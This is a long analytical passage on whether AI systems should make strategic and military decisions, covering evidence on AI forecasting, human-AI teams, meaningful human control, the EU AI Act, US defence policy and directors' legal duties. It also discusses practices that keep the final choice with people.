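The first premise has strong support in forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events.

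*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that superforecasters typically score 68.9 on a forecasting benchmark, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone who calls everything a coin toss would score 50, and someone with perfect foresight would score 100. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. A head-to-head contest was similarly close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

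Planners also need conditional forecasts, which are harder. For example, the medical device maker's board wants to know what will happen if it builds a factory in Brazil. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If the company builds factories only where demand is already growing, sales will usually rise after it builds one, whether or not the factory caused the rise.

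Ranking whole plans is closer to what a board does. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had LLMs compare business models two at a time and pick the one more likely to succeed. They used 60 business models written by AI and 60 from a competition. Single answers were unreliable. For the AI-written business models, Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports that the rate at which LLMs picked the same winner after the researchers swapped the order ranged from 42% for Claude 2 with one prompt to 81% for GPT-4 Turbo.

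The researchers then combined many answers from different LLMs, prompts and assumed roles, such as founder or investor. The combined scores correlated with human experts' scores at about 0.67 in both sets. Adding more answers helped more than adding variety. The combined ranking matched the experts' choice of best business model in five of ten industries in the first set and four of ten in the second. With about six business models per industry, random guessing would match in one or two.

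Those LLMs are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But Doshi and colleagues compared them with expert opinion, not commercial success. A system that agreed perfectly with the experts would share all their mistakes, so this comparison can't show that AI is better than they are. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal Strategy Science, describes a study that used a real outcome, the stock market's reaction to acquisitions, which machine-learning models predicted better than human decision-makers did. That reaction reflects what investors expect from a deal, which may differ from how the deal turns out.

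AI has also beaten experts at designing research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each participant planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did everyone's programming. The study compared the computing time each model needed to reach a given score with that of the best expert attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

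Designing experiments is like planning because both commit limited resources to uncertain ideas. But TasteVal's participants could get a reliable score within minutes and try again. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. A board choosing a ten-year plan gets even less feedback than the model did on those problems.

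The participants also didn't choose which problems were worth solving, and skill at choosing them is hard to score. For a separate benchmark, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. The company estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

### When people can overrule the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence for the second premise. It pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI older than today's language models. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

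The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where AI was stronger, the team fell 0.54 standard deviations short of AI alone. Where people were stronger, the team beat both by 0.46. One set of experiments included both cases, with an AI that was equally accurate on two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
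| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. As the AI improves, reviewers also have fewer mistakes to catch and more right choices to spoil. Suppose an AI chooses between two plans and is right 60 times in 100. A reviewer who catches half of its mistakes but overturns 6% of its right choices corrects 20 decisions and spoils 3.6. If a better AI is right 90 times in 100, the same reviewer corrects 5 and spoils 5.4, so the results are slightly worse than if the AI had decided alone.

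In general, if the AI is right with probability a, overruling it improves the results only when the reviewer is more than a / (1 − a) times as likely to overturn a wrong choice as a right one. That ratio is 1.5 for the first AI and 9 for the second. A reviewer who improves the results can therefore start to worsen them after the AI is upgraded, even if the reviewer's judgment is as good as before.

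In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. As in earlier research, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI working alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task.

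If teams of people and AI do worse than the better of the two would alone, that doesn't prove an organisation should remove the people, because it may not know in advance which is better for a given decision. Suppose AI is right on 80% of one half of a company's decisions and 60% of the other half, while people are right on 60% of the first half and 80% of the second. Always using AI, or always using people, would be right 70% of the time. Teams that are right 75% of the time on both halves would do better than either policy, even though they are less accurate than the better party on each half.

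Ideally, a company would use people's judgment where the AI fails, but researchers have found this difficult. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, chose between human and AI answers according to how confident each was. This raised accuracy from 68.9% with AI alone to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so the method captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain.

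In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used tasks on which people (62.5% accuracy) and AI (65.3%) were about equally good. Picking the right source every time would have given 78.0% accuracy, but the selection methods they tried did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

Help from AI also seemed to make people worse at catching its errors. In one version, Gemini split each question into parts and usually filled in the answers for people to review. People's overall accuracy was 64.5% with this help, two percentage points higher than without it. But on the questions Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8% with the help and 36.2% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause.

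People can also waste good advice by giving it too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance for this reason.

### From better judgment to the right to decide

The second premise is well supported for tasks where AI is clearly stronger and people have no good way to spot its mistakes. It is much less clear whether it holds for strategy. *Can AI Do Strategy?* proposes that how much authority organisations give to AI will depend on whether they can score its decisions repeatedly, limit or reverse the damage from errors, state what a good result is, and assign responsibility.

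The device maker could meet all four conditions if it let AI adjust spare-part prices each week within a 5% band. The choice between Brazil and Poland fails at least the first two, because the company won't make enough such choices to score the AI and can't easily reverse a decision to build a factory.

A supporter of AI-led decisions can answer that nobody has measured how accurate directors' decisions are either. If the lack of a track record counts against the software, it should count against the board too. This reply is fair, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer people for major strategic choices, and the case for human choice needs other grounds.

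### Two directors and one forecast

One reason for people to keep the final choice is that they disagree about aims. Choosing a plan depends on how much each result matters, as well as on a forecast of what would happen under each plan.

Suppose two directors accept the same forecast. The Brazilian factory has a 60% chance of earning €20 million and a 40% chance of losing €10 million. The Polish distributor will earn €5 million for certain. The first director counts gains and losses equally, but the second counts each euro lost as heavily as €2.50 gained, because a loss would force the company to lay off staff.

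| Plan | First director's valuation (€ million) | Second director's valuation (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Build the Brazilian factory | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 | 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 |
| Buy the Polish distributor | 5 | 5 |

The first director should choose Brazil, and the second should choose Poland. Neither has made a mistake, and an AI that recommended the same plan to both would be taking a side.

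A better forecast could still end their disagreement. The first director prefers the factory whenever its chance of success is above 50%, and the second when it is above about 67%, so they disagree only when the chance is between those two figures. If new evidence raised the chance to 80%, both would build, and if it lowered the chance to 40%, both would buy. Other disagreements would remain even with a perfect forecast. If everyone knew that the factory would earn €20 million and eliminate 100 jobs at home, the directors could still disagree about whether to build it.

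The best argument against people keeping the final choice is that leaders could set the aims and let AI choose the plan. An AI might apply a director's priorities more consistently than the director does. But this only works if the stated aims cover everything that matters, and simple targets rarely do.

The device maker wants to earn a third of its revenue abroad. Suppose it earns €80 million at home and €20 million abroad. It could meet the target immediately by cutting its home sales to €40 million, which no director wants. *Can AI Do Strategy?* calls this a central problem for automating strategy, citing Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A director who sees the final plan can object that it doesn't serve the company's aim, and may be able to state that aim only after seeing the plan.

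Reviewing a plan this way also helps people discover where they disagree. According to the essay, the sociologist James Evans argues that AI should expose productive disagreement in an organisation instead of giving a single recommendation.

### Novel situations

Another argument for human choice is that AI lacks data for new situations. Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar quoted in the same debate, argues that AI can't do strategy because it recombines past patterns, while strategists have to reason about possible futures.

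AI models learn from the past, but so do people, and AI forecasters have done well on one-off events. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model check 540 final submissions from AI models for components that didn't exist in the literature. It found none, but it also found none in the human experts' submissions. If neither a board nor an AI has seen anything like the situation before, its novelty is a better reason for choosing a reversible plan than for trusting either of them.

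### Responsibility for the result

Someone also has to be accountable for a strategic decision. Shareholders can remove a director and voters can remove a minister, but neither can punish software. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that political and ethical choices can be built into a military system's design, where commanders don't see them and nobody is clearly accountable for them.

One reply is that the people who select and deploy an AI system can answer for its choices, as a board answers for a manager it appoints. A director who signs a plan they cannot check may only be there to take the blame. Accountability therefore requires an identifiable person with real power over the system, but that person need not approve every decision. This reply is less convincing for a decision to go to war, because citizens may reasonably expect their leaders to have their own reasons for it, beyond having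 chosen a good system.

### Loss of skill

People may lose skills they stop using. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat apply this to what the military theorist Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. They argue that officers develop this ability by making judgments themselves, so an army that relies on AI may eventually have no one able to overrule the AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a related worry, moral deskilling, in which people who hand difficult ethical choices to machines become less able to make them.

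Both arguments are plausible, but neither work measured a loss of skill. In the experiment by Dobos and colleagues, 81 trainee officers watched short clips of a stranger near friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Labels that imitated AI recognition software made no detectable difference to their decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. People who ignore AI won't lose their skills by deferring to it, though an experiment with twelve clips can't show what happens after years of use. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* also don't show how AI affects skill in the long term.

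Planning can also teach people things that the finished plan doesn't contain. Harford compares asking AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay, because either way the person misses out on the thinking. A scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to consider possible futures. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce political polarisation among participants.

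A board that makes one major choice a year, however, gets little practice from making it. It could maintain its skills better by working through dozens of past or invented cases while AI made the live decisions. Some skills may not be worth keeping if the software is always available and always better. An army can't assume its software will always be available, because an enemy may disable it.

### Errors that spread

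If many organisations let the same model decide, one flaw in it could affect all of them at once. Asking several models gives only limited protection if their errors are correlated. When n models are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates leaves a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of a single model's error variance. If ρ is 0.6, averaging ten models leaves 64% of the variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 60%.

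People can add more variety than a second AI model. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, but only about 0.41 between those of people and a model. Human boards also share errors, since many hire the same consultants and follow the same fashions. People's mistakes may also become more like the AI's once they have seen its answer, as the results with Gemini's help suggest. A human vote is therefore a good safeguard against shared errors only if the voters have formed their own view.

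### What experiments could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test whether AI can predict the consequences of a choice. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real factory. Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and the real world, although the real world is harder to predict.

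A company with hundreds of branches could test whether overruling AI makes decisions worse by letting AI make certain decisions at some randomly chosen branches and letting managers overrule it at the others. To measure loss of skill, it could have two groups of planners work without AI for a day, let only one group use AI for a year, and then have both work without it for another day. Giving people and several models the same past cases would show how often they make the same mistakes. These tests would provide some evidence, though none would reproduce a choice that a company makes once in a generation.

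Other disagreements are about values. Experiments cannot determine how heavily to weigh a loss against a gain, whose jobs matter most, or how much decision quality people should give up to keep the choice with someone they can remove from office. Suppose a trial showed that the device maker lost €300,000 a year by letting its directors overrule AI. One shareholder might find that a reasonable price for having people in charge, and another might call it a waste. If a similar trial in a health ministry showed that more people died when officials could overrule AI, many people who would accept the €300,000 loss might change their minds about keeping people in charge.

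## What human oversight requires

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, question, change and stop what an AI system contributes to a decision. Leaving the final choice with people does little good if they can't tell good advice from bad, or can't stop a plan they recognize as bad.

### Four conditions

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computing seminars, to agree on what oversight involves. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. Its measure of oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so a reviewer who reads every page but would never catch a mistake does not meet the standard.

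*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, argues that an overseer needs relevant knowledge, causal power over the system and its effects, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In an office, self-control depends largely on time and attention, and intentions depend largely on what the organisation rewards, so planning staff also need time and reasons to object.

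According to Gaube and colleagues, understanding depends on whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. Any of these could fail when a planner at the medical device maker reviews an AI-written shortlist. If the software doesn't keep the plans it dropped, the planner can't examine them. If the warning about late-paying Brazilian hospitals is on page 40 of an appendix, the planner may never read it. And a planner who reads that hospitals pay after 270 days may not know that the company's cash would last only 200. Asking the AI for an explanation won't necessarily help, since Gaube and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not reliably lead to understanding or better interventions.

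An overseer needs permission to intervene, the skill to do so and an intervention that would fix the problem. A planner may be allowed to reject the shortlist, but few would do so if it meant going to the board with nothing. Planners would have much more power if they could restore a dropped plan, change the weight on each aim or have colleagues redo part of the analysis without the software. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes debates about oversight for concentrating on the person who operates a system, when the system may already have shaped which futures look realistic. Ji writes mostly about personal choices such as careers, but the criticism fits a shortlist well.

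The time oversight takes is easy to underestimate. Reading all 60 market reports at 20 minutes each would take the planner 20 hours. A manager who allows two hours leaves time for only six. If only one of the 60 contains the crucial warning, six chosen at random have a 10% chance of including it. Attention is scarce too, because people are bad at passively watching for rare mistakes.

Automation can also leave fewer people who know the underlying evidence. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken the US military 2,000 people in 2003. It predicts similar gains in other military planning, without any loss of human judgment. But most of the 2,000 had some contact with the underlying evidence, and any of them might have noticed a problem.

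The last condition, a reason to object, is the easiest for organisations to undermine. Amoroso and colleagues repeat an argument by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that someone who overrides an AI will take the blame if the override goes wrong, while someone who follows it can blame the AI. If a needless delay costs the device maker €100,000 and an undetected flaw costs it €1.9 million, the company would want its planner to object whenever the chance of a flaw is above 5%. But if a needless objection hurts the planner's career three times as much as silence about a flawed plan, a planner who thinks only of their career will object only when that chance is above 75%. The company then won't hear about a flaw that the planner thinks is between 5% and 75% likely, even though it would want to.

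Few people could meet all four conditions alone, so Gaube and colleagues spread oversight over at least three layers. At the device maker, they might look like this:

| Layer | Who might do it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The planner handling this year's shortlist | The summary, the ranking and the dropped plans | Correct a figure or restore a plan |
| Systemic | An analyst who follows the software across many plans | Past forecasts against later sales, and the kinds of plan it tends to drop | Change its settings or recommend a replacement |
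| Compliance | The company's lawyer | Legal and contractual duties, and records of who reviewed what | Require changes or suspend its use |

The systemic layer will get more information from the company's monthly sales forecasts than from its few strategic choices. Dividing the work also creates a new risk that no one takes responsibility, as Gaube and colleagues found when they tried their framework on a hiring system with two official overseers.

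### Six options, or only one

Having a choice also affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 274 people who each watched ten short videos of a self-flying delivery drone getting into trouble. In each video, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI left one group all six actions and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others. A correct action always remained on the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one crash.

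Faas and colleagues found that people with only one selectable action felt less responsible for a crash than people in the other three groups. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions. The group with one action was also the most accurate. The other three were about equally accurate, perhaps because the AI removed the worst actions first and few people would have picked those anyway.

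Faas and colleagues conclude that a designer can remove poor options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They add that a choice between one suitable and one unsuitable action would not be meaningful, and that it would be unreasonable to hold the overseer responsible for it. The right to reject every option was also of little use. People used it in fewer than 2% of decisions, since doing nothing couldn't save the drone. A board's right to send back every plan is of just as little use if the deadline will pass before staff can write new ones.

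The experiment also suggests that feeling responsible is poor evidence of being in control. Participants filled in the questionnaire right after a crash that none of them could have prevented, yet those with two or more actions felt more responsible than those with one. Some of them may have been thinking of earlier crashes, which were more often their own fault. Even so, directors who pick one of three plans could feel fully responsible for the choice when the software had already ruled out the best plan. The participants were novices with nothing at stake, so the test is worth repeating with experienced planners.

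### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have confronted the problem of human approval that is only a formality. In 2013 Article 36, a British weapons policy organisation, contrasted meaningful human control with perfunctory control, in which a person presses a button without understanding what will follow.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the term more precisely in 2018 with two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, a system's behavior must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what the system can do and recognize their own moral responsibility for its effects.

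Suppose the bank halves the device maker's credit line, and the directors now care much more about cash. If the planning software still ranks the Brazilian factory first because nobody can enter the change, it isn't tracking their reasons. Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is capable. The vendor's engineers understand the model but know nothing about the company's finances, while the head of planning knows the finances but not why the model drops certain plans. Unless someone knows enough about both, nobody understands what the system will do in this company's case.

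Neither condition requires a person to approve every output. Software that adjusts spare-part prices could meet both if a well-informed manager has chosen the limits it works within. A board could vote on every ranked plan and still meet neither condition.

Amoroso and colleagues extend the idea of meaningful human control from weapons to decision support. They start from the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 position that people must be able to judge whether a weapon's use is limited to legitimate military targets, and to intervene. An advisory system does not fire weapons, but it can distort people's picture of the situation. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to be able to check what the system claims to have detected, consider its recommendations carefully, estimate the effects of acting on them and filter the information it supplies. They propose interfaces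 that slow people down at high-stakes points, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism as well as procedure.

Oversight requirements meant for fast military operations only partly apply to strategic planning. A planner can examine the assumptions and data behind a forecast of a rival's prices in 2031, but can't yet check whether the forecast is correct.

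An essay from the Lieber Institute argues that control over military AI extends across a system's whole life, starting with the choice of which system to invest in. It also argues that rules requiring people to spend time on the output may help but probably won't be enough. For the device maker, then, some of the most important oversight happens when it buys the software, which may be its best chance to insist on a record of every plan the software discards.

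### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act includes much of what the four conditions require. Suppliers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article deals with incentives, so a company could comply with both and still promote the staff who approve recommendations fastest.

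These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed many of them. The Act's main list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duties for these uses now begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, shows that this date applies to the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

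Setting a company's strategy isn't on the list. As with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 14 might apply only later, for instance if the device maker bought the Polish distributor and used AI to choose which of its managers to promote. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as purely military planning software.

### US policy on human judgment over force

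In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The policy dates from 2012, and its latest update was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

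The directive applies only to weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this excludes software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive and require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target, and readable records of the AI's reasoning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system. Either change would cover targeting, but it is not clear that either would cover a ten-year defence plan.

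On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also called for a general policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover planning software. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is close to the Dagstuhl group's view of oversight.

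Congress has also concentrated on weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Sen. Mark Kelly, would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly also added a provision on lethal force to the annual defence bill. The effect of wider rules would still depend on whether people follow them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's existing guidelines.

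CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders who use decision support systems to ask whether they understand what the system is for, whether its data support its conclusions, and what people and software can and can't do together. CSET also distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models don't exist. A system might accurately predict when a convoy will arrive but not how the enemy will respond to it, even if it presents both predictions with equal confidence.

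CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system, and that operators receive thorough training, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations. It also recommends that units renew their certification regularly, record the system's flaws and users' mistakes, and appoint an officer for responsible AI. These recommendations are for military operations, but a planning department could adopt most of them. The device maker might allow AI to summarise market reports but not to decide how many domestic jobs a foreign factory is worth. Certification would be harder because examiners would have few known results to score a strategic planner against.

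### What company directors owe

Company law applies to strategic planning more directly, because directors' duties cover whatever the board decides. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, courts generally won't second-guess a business decision if the directors acted in good faith and informed themselves first.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent because they agreed to sell it without properly informing themselves about what it was worth. They approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation, and most of them hadn't known beforehand what the meeting was for. The court ruled against them even though the buyer was offering far more than the market price of the shares.

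A board that approved an acquisition based on an AI-written summary might be in a similar position. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes these advisers as persons, so directors who consult a chatbot themselves may have less protection than directors who rely on a planning officer who used the chatbot and checked its work. Australian courts presume that directors' reliance on advice was reasonable only if the directors assessed the advice independently. British directors have a duty to exercise independent judgment.

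These duties give directors a reason to ask how staff produced a board paper and what the software left out. Directors are less likely to have to pay damages for carelessness than *Van Gorkom* suggests, because Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt them, and many have done so. Ministers who choose a defence strategy answer mainly to parliament and voters, who may not learn for years what advice the ministers relied on.

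### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. The promise of human review then makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

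The same thing could happen at the device maker. Suppose its software keeps dropping good plans, and the head of planning signs each shortlist without being able to see what was dropped. When a rival succeeds with one of those ideas, the board dismisses the head of planning and keeps the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name an accountable person for each engagement. That person could also take the blame for the software's mistakes, unless they have the power to refuse to use it.

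Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. Faas and colleagues share some of Green's doubts. They ask whether the law should require human oversight where people add so little, because decisions in their experiment were most accurate when participants had no real choice.

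One reply is that Green's evidence counts against badly designed oversight. Gaube and colleagues agree that a powerless overseer creates an illusion of control, and they want organisations to give overseers the conditions they lack and test whether oversight works. Their systemic and compliance layers resemble part of Green's proposal, since people above the individual user can change or suspend the system. This reply is promising but unproven. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped people think through roles and risks, but they didn't measure whether it prevented harm.

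Johann Laux, a legal scholar who also contributed to the Dagstuhl framework, argues that institutions should distrust their overseers as well as their algorithms. Laux borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. A planning department could apply these without much trouble, for instance by having two people review each shortlist and changing the reviewers every year.

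Green studied government algorithms, many of which handle large numbers of similar cases, while a board has days to discuss a single plan. That difference may well make directors better overseers, but it also makes Green's demand for evidence harder to meet. The device maker could test whether its planners notice a missing report or a false sales figure, but it could not find out soon enough to be useful whether its directors recognise bad strategic advice.

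## Working methods that keep the choice with people

The device maker can't find out in time whether its directors recognise bad strategic advice, but it can change how the advice reaches them. Warning them about bias is unlikely to be enough. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), an article about experts who assess people's mental health for courts, argues that knowing about your biases doesn't remove them. It recommends fixed procedures instead, such as controlling the order in which experts see information.

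### Judging before the advice arrives

Directors who write down a preferred plan and a sales estimate before reading the AI's analysis have something of their own to compare it with, which counters anchoring and deference. In the experiment *Judge first, then ask*, this practice helped people when the AI was wrong but hurt them when the AI was right.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors scored 75% on written cases without AI, 82% when they diagnosed first, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI scored 87% on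 its own, so relying on it usually helped, which may not be true of strategic advice.

Judging first added little time, at 688 seconds per case against 631. A more serious problem was that the doctors pasted their own answers into the system. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the prompt and 3% when they weren't. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's view did not always work. Directors should therefore keep their first judgments out of the prompt.

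Forming a judgment before seeing AI advice may suit urgent work less well. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes earlier research suggesting that, under time pressure, showing people advice before they make a first decision may balance speed and accuracy better. A board with days to decide usually has time to form its own judgment first.

### Arguments without a recommendation

A recommendation can sway directors towards one plan, and an explanation of it can sway them further. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) advocates systems that present competing options with evidence for and against each. Such a system would give the device maker's board the case for and against both Brazil and Poland, without ranking the two countries.

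*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs, including no AI, a recommendation, and evidence without a recommendation. The 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text. Because equal performance can hide a bias, the researchers measured how well people distinguished texts with the theme from texts without it separately from how readily they said the theme was present. Suppose two boards each review 50 good plans and 50 bad ones. One approves 45 good and 25 bad plans, and the other approves 25 good and 5 bad. Both make 70 correct decisions, but the first approves five times as many bad plans.

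Removing the recommendation leaves the AI's other influences in place. Sivaraman and colleagues treat every piece of AI information, not just a recommendation, as a separate cue that can influence a decision. Whoever chooses the arguments still has influence. The directors also have to do more of the weighing, and they lose the benefit of a recommendation when the AI is right.

### The Behavioural Insights Team trial

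The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that applies behavioural science to policy, measured what people gain and lose from different kinds of AI help. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. BIT randomly assigned them to four conditions:

- no AI (1,163 people)
- AI on request, a chatbot they could consult or ignore (1,018)
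- AI shown by default, where they had to send it at least one message before answering (862)
- AI that prompts reflection, with the same requirement but a chatbot told to ask questions instead of giving answers (750)

All three chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each participant faced four scenarios, and BIT varied a detail that should have had little or no effect on the choice.

The decoy scenario offered an online magazine subscription for $59 or print and online together for $125. Half the participants also saw print alone for $125, a clearly worse deal. In the sunk-cost scenario, participants had paid a non-refundable $300 or $30 for a hotel meeting room before a library offered a better one for free. BIT tested outcome bias with a story in which taxi drivers learned that one route made 11% of drivers late and another made 15% late. They took the better route and either arrived on time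 or got stuck behind a truck, then chose a route for next time. For the anchoring question, participants saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before being asked how many babies are born in the United States each day.

The table shows how much the detail changed people's answers, so smaller numbers mean less bias. Some figures are calculated from BIT's regressions.

| Bias | No AI | AI on request | AI by default | AI that prompts reflection |
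|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy: fall in the share choosing the $59 subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk cost: rise in the share keeping the hotel | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: rise in the share choosing the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: shift in the median estimate | 24,000 births | 9,600 births | 2,000 births | 20,000 births |

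AI by default clearly reduced three of the four biases but made the fourth, the decoy effect, about three times as large. AI on request clearly reduced only anchoring and also strengthened the decoy effect. The reflective chatbot produced no clear change in any of the four.

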